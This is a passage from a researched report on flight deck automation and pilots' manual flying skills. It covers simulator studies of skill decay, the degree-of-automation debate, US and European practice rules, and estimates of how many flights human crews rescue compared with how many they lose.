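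Haslbeck and colleagues also avoided volunteers, because they expected better pilots to come forward for a test of manual flying. Casner's 16 pilots were volunteers, and none flew short-haul, so nobody could tell whether they flew worse than pilots who land every day.

Gillen compared wide-body and narrow-body pilots and found no significant difference. The groups had only 12 and 18 pilots, and five-point grades are coarse, so the study could have missed a real difference. Gillen thought the wide-body pilots' extra years on older aircraft had probably offset the fact that the narrow-body pilots had done far more takeoffs and landings recently.

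*Flying the Needles* attributes the loss to flight deck automation in its subtitle, but its comparison does not isolate automation's effect. The Airbus A320 and A340 have closely similar cockpits, and short-haul crews also use the autopilot heavily. Much of the difference between the fleets is in how often their pilots land. Veillette's 1995 experiment, which Haslbeck and colleagues describe, tested automation more directly. Airline pilots used to automated aircraft strayed further from the ideal path than pilots used to conventional ones.

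If landings are what maintain pilots' manual flying skills, current operations protect those skills better than they seem to, because crews still fly most landings themselves. That protection would end if automatic landing became routine. Airlines could then go through a period when they still relied on pilots to land by hand after a failure, even though few pilots had recently landed manually.

Pilots may not notice how much their skills have declined. About four in five of Gillen's 30 pilots agreed that their basic instrument skills had declined over time, yet all 30 agreed, at least somewhat, that they could fly a takeoff with an engine failure, an approach and a missed approach on raw data. Airlines therefore cannot rely on pilots' own ratings to decide who needs practice.

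### Knowledge of the automation fades too

A pilot who takes over has to understand what the automation was doing, and that knowledge can also decay. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study by the manufacturer Honeywell for the FAA, tested 24 Airbus A320 and Boeing 737 pilots. Eight met the US rules on recent flying, eight had last flown the aircraft 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight had been away for one to two years. The pilots flew seven scenarios on a trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles, including a change of plan by air traffic control in cruise and a descent in which they had to manage speed and height together.

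Knowledge of how the flight management computer, autopilot, autothrottle and flight director work and interact seemed to fade more than other knowledge. Gathering information, combining it and making estimates also seemed more fragile than predicting, planning and communicating. Pilots who had been away for more than a year did the fragile tasks slightly less often. These patterns are tentative because each group had eight pilots, and Lubold and colleagues concluded that time away did not explain all of the differences.

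Pilots who fly every week use the automation constantly, so this loss mainly affects those returning after a long gap. It still complicates the idea of manual backup, because a pilot who could fly well on raw data but had forgotten what HOLD does to the autothrottle would be a weak backup in a situation like Asiana 214's.

The effect of automation on skill is easier to isolate in flight planning because researchers can train people on it from scratch. Volz and Dorneich did this in *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning*. Everyone planned a flight by hand in the first session. For the next three sessions, one group kept working by hand, another alternated between hand and software, and the rest used only the software. Everyone worked by hand again in the last session. The sessions were two weeks apart, so the experiment took about eight weeks.

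The group that had used only software lost the most skill and found the final task the hardest work, while the group that had kept working by hand lost the least. Because the researchers decided who used the software and measured the same people before and after, the experiment is better evidence that automation itself caused the loss than any of the cockpit studies. But the task was planning on the ground, and participants were tested eight weeks after a first lesson rather than twenty years into a career. People forget newly learned skills faster, so the experiment probably exaggerates how quickly an experienced professional would decline.

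### From weak performance to lost skill

The simulator studies show that pilots perform a task badly, but not that they used to perform it well. Casner and colleagues had no scores from the 747 pilots' early careers. The long-haul captains in Germany may have flown more smoothly at 30, or they may have trained under different standards. Following the same pilots for ten years would settle this, but airlines replace aircraft and change training in that time. Lubold and colleagues tested participants a second time, but to study time away from flying, not time spent on autopilot.

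The 747 study's results could also be too reassuring about later generations of pilots, because every pilot in it had practiced raw-data flying thoroughly in training, before automation took over most of the work. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings depend on this and may not hold if airlines cut basic training. Mengelkoch's experiment supports their concern, since the group with more training stayed ahead after four months. The operators Bainbridge described as "riding on" old skills would do fine in a test like this, but their successors might not.

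Pilots in a simulator are not in danger, and this can bias results in either direction. They know the researchers have probably planned something, so they are more alert than a crew three hours into a quiet night flight, and they are not afraid. But they may try less hard when nothing is at stake, and they lack the help that a real copilot, dispatcher or controller would give. The startled overcontrol on Air France 447 is very difficult to reproduce in pilots who know they are safe.

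The accident rate depends on how often crews rescue a flight, which is r in the earlier formula. These studies instead measure how precisely pilots fly, in units such as knots, feet and dots. A pilot who drifts two dots off the beam and goes around has failed the test but rescued the flight. Skill decay very likely lowers r, but these measurements don't show by how much.

### Does more automation make recovery worse?

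The pilots in these studies had lost skill over years. In other experiments, researchers have tested whether people handle a failure worse when the automation was doing more of the work just before it, even if their skills are unchanged. They call this idea the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. More automation should improve performance and reduce workload when it works, but make performance worse when it fails, partly because people lose track of the situation.

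*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarizes the main evidence, a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them helped write. The meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation (DOA). A system counted as more automated if it did more of the same job or took over a later stage of the work, such as choosing an action rather than only displaying information.

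Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the analysts ranked the conditions within each one and measured how consistently the ranks moved together. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance was 0.51. In the nine experiments that measured how well people took over by hand after a breakdown, the correlation between automation and takeover performance was −0.34. More automation therefore usually made takeovers worse, but the ranks don't show by how much.

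The pattern was much stronger in six experiments comparing automation that only collects and interprets information with automation that also recommends or chooses the action. In these experiments, the figure for routine performance rose to 0.68 and the figure for takeovers fell to −0.90. The analysts think this is because people stay aware of the situation when they choose their own actions, but not when they only approve or watch the machine's.

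Most of the participants were students doing simplified tasks, and only three of the experiments used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the idea on professionals. Licensed crews ran test procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, both by hand and with three increasing degrees of help from a computerized procedure system. Contrary to the prediction, the crews' awareness of the situation rose with the degree of automation. Their workload did not fall, and they handled failures no worse.

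Jamieson and Skraaning had already argued in 2018 that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so an experiment on a simple system cannot predict how people will perform in a control room. After their own test, they concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The component that failed was a valve in the plant, and the computerized procedure system went on working. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself.
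- The test of awareness asked the crews which readings were important, not what the readings were at that moment. Someone who knows the plant well can answer that without following events.
- The operators' own ratings of how far out of the loop they felt did follow the predicted pattern, and the paper gave them little weight.
- Eight crews in each condition may be too few to detect a difference in how they handled failures.
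- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so nobody could compare ordinary days with bad ones.

The objection about the valve is the most serious. A system that guides a crew through a plant fault should help more when it does more, as long as it keeps working, and that would explain the result without contradicting the model. The point about awareness is also strong, because awareness was the only measure that moved against the prediction. The others matter less. A small sample can hide a difference, but it does not explain why awareness rose. Operators' feelings are weak evidence, as Gillen's confident pilots illustrate. The lack of a measure of routine performance does not affect the disputed claim about failures.

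In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their skeptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues accepted that their meta-analysis had few studies of real operators and said the question remained open for complex workplaces. Both sides can be right about different failures. More automation probably helps pilots when a fault occurs in the aircraft but the automation still works, such as an engine failure with the autopilot on. The student experiments predict trouble when the automation itself fails, as it did on Air France 447.

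Cockpit automation already chooses speeds, paths and steering commands, whereas US controllers still choose most solutions themselves. If software began to choose those solutions, controllers would move from automation that shows information to automation that chooses actions, the shift that the meta-analysis found so harmful.

However, there is much less evidence about controllers than about pilots. One of the three expert experiments in the meta-analysis involved air traffic control, and it found that a higher degree of automation made no difference, either in normal operation or after a breakdown. But this single experiment lasted only hours, so it cannot show what controllers could still do after a decade of accepting a computer's solutions.

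## Keeping manual skills usable through practice

Regular practice should slow the skill losses that the simulator studies found. Airlines can provide it in simulators or on passenger flights. Regulators in the United States and Europe recommend both, but their binding rules mostly cover maneuvers that pilots rehearse in simulators. Airlines decide how much hand flying to allow on passenger flights.

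### What practice has to supply

Pilots can only maintain a skill they have learned well. The FAA advises airlines to treat manual flying as the foundation for a pilot's other technical skills and to stress it from the start of training. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, cites Airbus's 2014 announcement that pilots learning its new A350 would spend their first simulator session flying by hand, before they were introduced to the automation.

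Practice must then recur before the skill has faded too far. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, estimates the interval with a simple model of forgetting:

R(t) = R(0) × e^(−λt)

In the model R(t) = R(0)e^(−λt), R(0) is a pilot's skill just after practice, R(t) is the skill left after t months without practice, and λ is the rate of loss. Leonidov assumes that cognitive flying skills fall by about 30 percent in four months and that a pilot should stay above 80 percent of full skill. With those figures, λ is about 0.09 per month, and skill falls to 80 percent after two and a half months. After a year without practice, about a third would remain.

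These numbers are rough. Leonidov credits the 30 percent to Casner and colleagues, who tested each 747 pilot only once and so could not measure a rate of loss. The model also leaves out the flying that airline pilots keep doing. Still, the estimate suggests that one session a year is too little for the thinking skills. Hand control fades more slowly, so pilots could probably practice it less often.

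What pilots practice matters as much as how often they practice. Following the flight director mainly exercises their hand skills, while raw-data flying also exercises their thinking skills. The FAA suggests that airlines let crews fly with different combinations of autopilot, autothrottle and flight director on. One combination is hand flying with the autothrottle engaged, which caused problems for both the 747 pilots in the simulator and the crew of Asiana 214.

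Pilots also need practice with faults they have not rehearsed. The FAA warns that many hand-flown exercises, such as an approach on one engine, are so familiar that they may not measure a pilot's underlying skill. It proposes surprise exercises instead, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without a flight director, autothrottle or guidance from controllers. The inspector general's auditors cite a 2013 NASA study that supports this advice. The researchers presented pilots with abnormal events both in the scripted form that airlines use for training and in a less predictable form, and concluded that the trained responses may not carry over well to real flights.

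### What regulators require and recommend

The main US rule on manual flying practice dates from 2013. It followed two crashes in 2009, Air France 447 and Colgan Air 3407, whose crew made the wrong control inputs in a stall near Buffalo. Airlines had to comply by 2019. Their pilots must now practice these maneuvers by hand in a simulator: departures and arrivals, slow flight, and recovery from stalls, upsets (dangerous attitudes or speeds) and bounced landings. They must also practice responding to a loss of airspeed readings, as happened on the Air France flight.

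Leonidov notes that neither the US nor the European rules specifically require manual practice more often than the yearly proficiency check. Examiners usually see only a short stretch of hand flying within a longer scenario.

The FAA's guidance goes further but has no legal force. Its 2022 circular on flight path management encourages pilots to occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and potentially a whole flight. The captain decides when, after weighing the weather, traffic, time of day, fatigue and the crew's experience. The circular advises airlines against blanket rules, such as a ban on hand flying at night. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them, which suggests that the FAA did not think anyone had established how much practice is enough. The circular is still current, and in late November 2026 the FAA's *Flight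 Standards Service* page listed no draft circulars on manual flying as open for comment.

The inspector general had criticized the FAA for recommending practice without checking whether it took place. For the 2016 audit, staff visited nine randomly chosen airlines, two of which discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of the two restricted it to "low-threat" environments, and its managers admitted that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them. Only two of the nine airlines analyzed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Senior FAA officials estimated that automation flies 90 percent of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported this. None of the nine specified how long pilots had to fly manually in initial simulator training, and an examiner told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during evaluations.

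The FAA agreed that it needed standards for judging whether pilots get enough manual practice, and pointed to the 2013 rule. The auditors were not satisfied, because the FAA had not shown how it knew that the rule's maneuvers would be enough. Their objection seems right, because a list of maneuvers only sets out what pilots must be able to do on the day of the test. A pilot could pass every year while hardly flying by hand in between.

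In a 2022 follow-up comparing the United States with other countries, the DOT Office of Inspector General sent questions to 50 aviation authorities, and 29 answered. Of these, 26 required training in at least some specific hand-flown scenarios, and 22 required airlines to have a policy on managing automation. The FAA told the auditors that it also required such a policy, but they found that it did not. It published its circular four months later, so US airlines now have detailed advice on what a policy should contain. The 21 authorities that did not reply may be less strict than those that did, so the survey probably overstates how strict authorities are worldwide.

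EASA is more cautious than the FAA about manual flying practice with passengers aboard. EASA's bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, revised in June 2025, encourages airlines to include hand flying in training and, "when feasible", on regular flights. It notes that the FAA raises the possibility of extensive manual flight in normal operations, but says airlines should first carefully assess the conditions in which pilots may practice. Some European airlines require full automation except during takeoff and landing, while others encourage crews to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. The bulletin is not mandatory, and EASA judged that the problem did not warrant a binding safety directive.

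EASA also wants airlines to base their programs on evidence-based training, in which they use data on crews' mistakes to choose what to practice. EASA's *EBT Manual* (2024) covers the European rules for approving and running such programs. This approach could expose weak hand flying if the data include hand flying.

International work on dependence on automation has moved slowly. In 2019 the United States, Canada, Peru, and Trinidad and Tobago presented a paper on the subject to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards. ICAO set up a group to study it, chaired by the FAA. *ICAO Study*, by Massy-Beresford and Broderick, reported the group's findings that training and guidance had not kept up with cockpit technology and that many pilots relied too much on automation. IFATCA (2026), the international federation of air traffic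 controllers' associations, lists dependence on automation among the subjects that ICAO's flight operations panel was still discussing in 2025.

### What airlines said in 2025

A survey published in December 2025 gives a more recent picture of what airlines do. Sunjoo Advani, head of the consultancy International Development of Technology, presented it at a training conference in a talk developed with Kathy Abbott of the FAA. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) lists the respondents as heads of training, training managers and chief pilots at 23 airlines around the world, although its summary gives the number as 22.

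Seven of the airlines, or about 30 percent, admitted that they knew little about how well their pilots flew by hand. About 17 percent trained manual flying only in simulators. All the European respondents said that they used both simulators and line flights, and claimed to know their pilots' proficiency. Advani doubted some of these answers because the safety department, rather than the training department, did the monitoring. Most respondents favored practice on line flights, but they disagreed about whether any of it should be mandatory.

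Judging by the comments, permission to fly by hand may change little on its own. Airlines use flight data monitoring, in which software searches recordings of each flight for moments when the aircraft went outside set limits. Respondents said that pilots leave the autopilot on because they fear being flagged if they stray while flying by hand. One commented, "They don't want to show up as being the bad guys." Less experienced pilots reportedly practice least, although they have the most to gain. Many airlines also discourage or prohibit hand flying on regular flights.

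This is awkward to fix because EASA's bulletin asks airlines to use the same monitoring to check whether hand flying is making their flights less precise. An airline needs the data to know whether practice is causing harm, but it could compare hand-flown approaches with other hand-flown approaches and treat small deviations as an expected part of practice. It could also use the recordings to track how often each pilot disconnects the autopilot, which most of the airlines in the 2016 audit did not know.

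Advani also reported, separately from the survey, that flight data from one airline outside Europe showed 25 to 30 percent of pilots applying a significant amount of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. An airliner's flight controls normally coordinate its turns, so pilots need little rudder until they are about to land. He also described an exercise in which a senior instructor struggled to fly straight and level in direct law, a fallback setting in which the flight control computers give the pilot less help. Advani said that he increasingly saw pilots cause oscillations with their own corrections.

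The survey is small, and its respondents were managers, who may not know what their pilots do or may describe it favorably. It is better evidence about airline policy than about skill. The rudder finding is stronger in one respect because it comes from measurements of real flights, but it covers only one airline, and the landings were not necessarily bad. It also lacks an earlier measurement for comparison. Those pilots may have learned to use the rudder that way in their first training aircraft, and if so, more practice of the same habit would not correct it.

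### How few landings long-haul pilots make

Some pilots could get little practice on regular flights even if their airline encouraged it. On long flights, three or four pilots take turns resting, and only one of them can make the landing. The table compares three pilots who each spend 80 hours a month in the air. It assumes that crew members share takeoffs and landings equally, and that one takeoff and one landing together involve four minutes of hand flying.

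| | Long-haul, four pilots | Long-haul, three pilots | Short-haul, two pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each flight | 10 hours | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| Flights per month | 8 | 8 | 40 |
| Landings per pilot per month | 2 | 2.7 | 20 |
| Hand flying per month | 8 minutes | 11 minutes | 80 minutes |

Haslbeck and colleagues recorded similar numbers of landings among the pilots they tested in Germany. On 14-hour flights with four pilots, each pilot's landings would fall to about 1.4 a month. That would still satisfy the US rule on recent flying, which requires only three takeoffs and landings in 90 days and lets pilots make them in a simulator.

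The FAA advises airlines with these larger crews to make sure that every pilot regularly gets time flying by hand in a control seat. An airline cannot create more landings without scheduling more flights, but it can get more hand flying out of each one. If the pilot in the first column flew by hand from 10,000 feet, which might take 15 minutes, two landings a month would supply half an hour of practice. Flying on raw data during that time would also exercise the thinking skills.

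### Simulators and passenger flights compared

A simulator can give pilots the repetitions they don't get on regular flights. At ten minutes per approach, a pilot could fly six in an hour, which is as many landings as the long-haul pilot in a crew of four makes in three months. An instructor can also fail the airspeed displays or stall the aircraft, which would be too dangerous with passengers aboard. According to *Flight Simulators* (2026), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, the FAA considers simulators more cost-effective than aircraft because pilots can train on several scenarios in one session.

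Simulator practice is cheaper than flying an aircraft specially for training, but for routine hand flying, practice on passenger flights is cheaper still. It adds almost no cost, apart from a little fuel if the pilot follows a less efficient path than the computer would. Simulator practice takes crews off the schedule and needs an instructor and a machine, but it is worth the cost for events that are rare or dangerous.

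Flying a real aircraft is more realistic practice than using a simulator. Advani called simulators "fantastic tools" but said they are very forgiving and do not reproduce real weather, changing traffic, fatigue or genuine surprise. He also thought that pilots build confidence mainly in real flight. Simulators also have to match their aircraft, or crews may learn the wrong response. The number of simulators that the FAA oversees grew from 190 in 1990 to 1,181 at the end of 2025, while the number of staff who check them grew from 23 to 25. The FAA has coped partly by extending the interval between inspections from one year to as much as three for simulators with a good record. Two of the ten operators that GAO interviewed thought this could create safety problems.

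Traffic limits how much pilots can practice manual flying on regular flights. Because cruise normally requires automatic altitude hold, crews have to practice mostly in the climb and descent. Airports are also adopting precise satellite-based routes that pilots usually fly on autopilot. The inspector general counted more than 1,550 such procedures by 2016, and seven of the ten busiest US airports had significantly increased their use for arrivals between 2010 and 2013. In crowded airspace, an aircraft that strays from its path can disrupt others nearby, and the monitoring pilot has more to watch. Long-haul crews, who most need the practice, often arrive tired at these busy airports and so have the fewest suitable chances to get it.

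Sykes, in *The Cockpit Is the Worst Classroom We Have*, proposes that beginners do repetitive procedures, checklists and instrument work in good simulators, and use the aircraft to develop a feel for flying and consolidate their skills. Airline pilots could divide their practice in a similar way. They could train for unfamiliar faults in the simulator and fly raw-data approaches on the line in good weather and light traffic. Long-haul pilots could also do most of their repetition in the simulator. Neither setting fully replaces the other, because a calm approach does not teach a pilot to diagnose a failure, and diagnosing one in a simulator does not involve the fear of a real emergency.

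### Practice for controllers

Controllers get more everyday practice than pilots because they still choose most of their instructions themselves, but they have far fewer chances to practice without their equipment. A pilot can disconnect the autopilot on a quiet approach and reconnect it a minute later, whereas a controller can hardly switch off the radar while aircraft are relying on it. Controllers therefore need a simulator or a drill to practice working with degraded equipment.

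In 1998 the National Research Council recommended recurrent training in any manual skills that controllers would need for recovery, and in any different skills they would need in an emergency. The training also has to reach the right people, as the case of the untrained staff at Prestwick showed in 2023. The Council also wanted experiments on how quickly controllers respond to rare emergencies. Because people in a simulation expect trouble, it asked researchers to work out how to use their response times to estimate those in real operations.

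If software begins to choose solutions for controllers, they will need practice closer to a pilot's hand flying. The Council suggested automation that users can turn up or down, partly to maintain manual skills. A controller could resolve conflicts unaided for an hour when traffic is light. This would prepare them fairly well for the later stages of a failure, because managers cut traffic when systems go down, but poorly for the first few minutes, when traffic is still heavy.

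### Does practice prevent accidents?

There is good evidence that practice improves test scores, but no study seems to have shown that it reduces accidents. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, cautioned that the 2013 rule and a 2017 FAA alert on manual flying might not yet have had their full effect, and recommended that the FAA monitor data to see whether they were working.

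Leonidov gathered 73 cases of loss of control in flight from safety reports covering 2010 to 2024. In 41 of them, or 56 percent, the reports mentioned poor manual flying, slow recognition of what the aircraft was doing, or wrong control inputs. He takes this as strong justification for regular practice and proposes a program, which he has not tested in a trial. But the category could include crews who flew well but recognized too late what the aircraft was doing. The count also leaves out flights that pilots saved, and does not compare pilots who practiced with pilots who didn't. Leonidov says that the effect of lost skill on accident rates is hard to isolate.

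Accidents are too rare for a simple trial to show reliably whether practice prevents them. The 41 cases occurred in about 450 million flight hours, or one in every 11 million. Suppose that ten large airlines each fly 3.5 million hours a year, and that five of them introduce extra practice that halves the rate of such events. Over ten years, the five airlines without the extra practice would have about 16 events on average, and the other five about 8. Even if the practice had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven.

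Practice on passenger flights also carries some risk, which raises h, the rate of accidents that people cause. In the invented example behind the accident-rate table, increasing an unpracticed crew's chance of rescue from 0.90 to 0.99 prevents 9 accidents in every 10 million flights. That practice would be worthwhile only if the extra hand flying caused fewer than 9. Nobody has measured either number for real airlines, so the disagreement between the FAA and EASA over practice on passenger flights is a matter of judgment.

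To help estimate the effect of practice without waiting for crashes, an airline could give half its long-haul pilots a year of regular raw-data practice, then put all of them through unexpected failures in a simulator and compare how many crews in each group recovered safely. This would measure r, the chance of a rescue, more directly than existing studies do. A simulator would not reproduce the startle of a real emergency, but a program that did not improve recoveries there would be unlikely to improve them in the air.

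## Do human crews save more flights than they lose?

Practice is worthwhile only if crews rescue flights often enough to matter, and keeping crews at all makes sense only if they save more flights (f × r in the accident-rate formula) than they lose (h). Nobody counts saves the way investigators count accidents, because a saved flight usually just lands. Kramer, Etherington and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure* that "little or no quantitative data exists" on how many accidents crews avert.

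### What the 80 percent figure leaves out

People who want more automation often argue that human error contributes to up to 80 percent of accidents. In 2016, while planning a network of air taxis, Uber similarly argued that operators would want full autonomy as quickly as possible because pilot error was a leading cause of deaths. In a 2019 NASA report, *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues objected that Uber had assumed pilots make flying less safe without considering what they do on flights that end well.

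The NASA team compared this mistake with one from the Second World War. Military planners mapped the bullet holes on Allied aircraft that had returned, and at first wanted to add armor where the holes clustered. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that aircraft hit elsewhere had not come back. Accident files have the opposite gap, because they include the flights that crews lost and almost none of those they saved.

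The percentage of accidents caused by human error cannot show whether crews save more flights than they lose. Suppose pilots cause eight accidents a year and equipment failures cause two. Human error accounts for 80 percent of accidents whether pilots also save a thousand flights a year or none. If engineers halve the number of equipment accidents, the human share rises to 89 percent, even though pilots are flying no worse.

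### Holbrook's calculation

The NASA researcher Jon Holbrook tried to put the missing flights back into the picture. Holbrook (2021), in *Exploring Methods to Collect and Analyze Data on Human Contributions*, combined three figures. Airline jets worldwide made 244 million departures between 2007 and 2016 and had 388 accidents, which he defined as flights that destroyed the aircraft or killed someone. He attributed 80 percent of these accidents to human error. He also took it that crews manage a malfunction on 20 percent of normal flights. His colleague Barshi (2025), in *Why Didn’t They Just Follow the Procedure?*, set out the resulting numbers:

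| | Flights without an accident | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed to human intervention | 48,799,922 | 310 |
| Not attributed to human intervention | 195,199,690 | 78 |
| Total | 243,999,612 | 388 |

Dividing 48.8 million by 310 gives more than 157,000 interventions for every accident attributed to human error. The ratio is not very sensitive to the 80 percent figure, since it would be about 180,000 if human error played a part in 70 percent of accidents. It depends far more on how one interprets the 20 percent figure.

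Barshi prefers an even larger ratio of 628,865. He argues that pilots intervene in some way on every flight, so he divides all safe flights by all accidents. But the wings also contribute to every safe flight, so the same method would give them the same ratio.

Holbrook headed the calculation "A thought experiment" in his slides. His NASA team called it a "thought exercise" in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the magazine of ALPA, a pilots' union that campaigns against smaller crews. The calculation is useful for showing how few flights accident investigators study, but it does not show how many flights pilots saved.

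### Where the 20 percent comes from

The 20 percent comes from PARC/CAST (2013), a report by a working group of experts from the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions that studied how crews manage the flight path. The group used records from 9,155 flights around the world on which trained observers sat in the cockpit and noted anything that threatened the flight. If those flights were typical, a sample of that size would put the estimate within about one percentage point of the true share.

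The observers' category for aircraft malfunctions included faults that appeared in flight as well as defects that the crew knew about before departure and that the rules allow an airline to leave unrepaired for a time. A crew that planned around a broken generator therefore counted the same as a crew that had an engine fail in flight. The observers recorded malfunctions as threats but did not estimate what would have happened if the pilots had done nothing.

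Many of these flights probably didn't need rescuing. Airliners carry backup systems, and PARC/CAST noted that pilots regularly handle malfunctions with checklists. Software could carry out many of those checklists, and on some aircraft it already does some of the steps.

Other malfunctions have no checklist. In 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 pitched up sharply northwest of Perth because its software had accepted data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. The crew's manuals gave no specific instructions for the event, so the pilots had to work out how to control the aircraft. That was a true rescue, but the observers' total does not separate such cases from those involving a known defect in a spare part.

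Counting only malfunctions also leaves out other work that could prevent accidents. The observers recorded bad weather as a threat on almost 60 percent of flights, and only one flight in ten followed the plan the crew had originally entered in the flight computer. Holbrook's figure of 48.8 million is far too high as a count of rescues from malfunctions, but it includes no other kind of rescue.

PARC/CAST also compared 26 accidents with 20 major incidents, serious events that ended without an accident. Malfunctions occurred in more than half of the incidents but only 15 percent of the accidents. Crews' skill at handling malfunctions could explain this pattern, but so could the choice of incidents, since investigators often study an incident because its malfunction was unusual.

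### How many real rescues crews need

Holbrook's ratio is more useful as a break-even point than as a tally of flights saved and lost. Suppose removing pilots would have prevented all 310 accidents attributed to human error. Crews would still have saved more flights than they lost if more than 310 of the 48.8 million flights with malfunctions would have crashed without them. That is one in 157,000 of those flights, or one rescue in about 790,000 departures.

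This test is harsh on the pilots. Some of the 310 accidents, such as Air France 447, began with a failure that the crew then mishandled. Removing the crew would not have removed the failure, so these accidents belong to f(1 − r) in the formula, not to h. The 80 percent figure is also at the top of the usual range and covers people other than pilots. Kramer and colleagues cite the flight crew as a causal factor in over 60 percent of fatal accidents to large transport aircraft. At 60 percent, the break-even point would fall to 233 rescues in the decade.

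Famous rescues are far fewer than that number. Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, studied 14 accidents in which crews prevented a worse outcome. Five fall clearly within Holbrook's decade, including Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 that landed in Singapore in 2010 after an engine burst and damaged many of its systems. Adding the Hudson River landing of 2009 brings the total to six, or one in about 40 million flights.

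These are only the rescues that became well known. Losing airspeed readings at altitude rarely makes the news, but the French investigators' records contain 28 such flights on two Airbus models that crews brought through safely. That one fault accounts for nearly a tenth of the 310 rescues crews would need to break even. The autopilot had disconnected on those flights, and nothing else on board would have flown the aircraft for the rest of the trip. With thousands of other possible faults across a much larger fleet, crews have probably passed 310 comfortably.

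A supporter of automation can reply, as with Air France 447, that the autopilot disengaged only because its designers had left the problem to the pilots. The same reply applies even to United Airlines Flight 232, which seems to be a case that only people could have handled. In 1989, the aircraft lost all hydraulic power to its control surfaces, and the crew steered by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines. It broke up on landing at Sioux City, but 184 of the 296 people aboard survived. No designer had provided for this failure, but six years later NASA landed a similar jet with software that steered by engine thrust alone.

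Sarter and colleagues, by contrast, found that crews in such events recognize when a checklist does not fit the situation, and work out new solutions by trial and error when no checklist exists. The thrust software came after people had shown that the problem could arise and be survived, so it is stronger evidence that a known rescue technique can be automated than that machines can improvise one.

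Selecting accidents because the crew prevented a worse outcome makes crews look good. Sarter and colleagues correct for this slightly by also comparing similar emergencies that ended differently. One of their comparisons includes TransAsia Flight 235, a turboprop that lost power in one engine after taking off from Taipei in 2015. The crew mistakenly shut down the other engine, and 43 people died.

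### Two pilots, one pilot and a resting pilot

A simulator allows researchers to vary the crew and keep the fault the same, which real flights do not. NASA and the FAA did this with 36 airline pilots, all current on the Boeing 737-800, who formed 18 crews of two. Werfelman (2018), in *Cutting Back?*, describes the three arrangements that they compared:

- two pilots on duty throughout;
- two pilots aboard, one of whom rested in his seat wearing a device that blocked out sight and sound until his colleague called him back;
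- one pilot alone.

The crews flew from Denver to Albuquerque in a cockpit with no new technology. They flew normal trips, then trips with one of six faults, including unreliable airspeed, a fuel leak, a hydraulic leak, the loss of both generators and a runaway rudder trim. On the trips with faults, different pilots flew under each arrangement, so differences in ability could affect the comparison.

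Every flight landed safely, including those with one pilot. But pilots flying alone had a significantly higher workload when something failed. They dropped tasks and skipped steps in procedures, and they made more errors than the crews with a resting pilot. Crews of two followed checklists more consistently and accurately than either alternative, and they held the flight path better. Controlling the aircraft during the runaway trim took a lot of physical strength, and having a second pilot helped.

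| Pilots' own view of safety | Normal flight | Flight with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Two pilots on duty | Completely acceptable, or nearly | Reduced but preserved |
| One on duty, one resting | Completely acceptable, or nearly | Generally unacceptable |
| One pilot alone | Unacceptable | Generally unacceptable |

The ratings are weaker evidence than the errors because airline pilots have jobs at stake. These pilots had also spent their careers learning to divide the work between two people, and a pilot trained to fly alone, with equipment built for one, would probably have done better. Some of the ratings also seem to reflect worry about what might happen, since the pilots called flying alone unacceptable even on trips where nothing went wrong.

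By the rule for clean trials, even 100 safe landings in a row would allow a true failure rate of 3 in 100. Because nobody crashed, the experiment can measure how much the second pilot adds to the margin but not how much he adds to r. No run tested the aircraft without a pilot, so the experiment does not directly show whether software could have done the job. Werfelman reports that the researchers consider current automation "strong, silent and yet brittle" and inadequate for a smaller crew.

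### Safer aircraft, and what else changed

The best evidence for automation is the accident record over time. Airbus sorts jet airliners into four generations. Over their service lives, the early jets of the 1950s have had roughly 3 fatal accidents per million flights, and the jets of the 1960s, which had better autopilots, a little under 1. The rate is about 0.2 for the generation that introduced electronic displays and flight management computers in the 1980s. It is about 0.1 for the generation whose computers also protect against stalls and other extreme maneuvers, which began with the A320 in 1988.

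Particular kinds of accident have declined along with the total. Crews now fly working aircraft into mountains far less often than they used to. PARC/CAST attributes this to terrain warning systems and to approach procedures that guide the aircraft vertically as well as sideways. Loss of control, which usually involves a stall, is several times rarer in fourth-generation aircraft than in third-generation aircraft.

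Automation made these gains in two ways. A terrain warning works only if a pilot hears it and pulls up, so it helps pilots do their job. Stall protection acts by itself, overriding the pilot if necessary, so it is better evidence that software can replace a human skill.

However, all four generations carried pilots, so the record compares crews who had more automation with crews who had less, and includes no flights by automation alone. It does show that a smaller crew need not be more dangerous. Many early jets carried a third crew member, the flight engineer, and the accident rate kept falling as computers took over most of that job.

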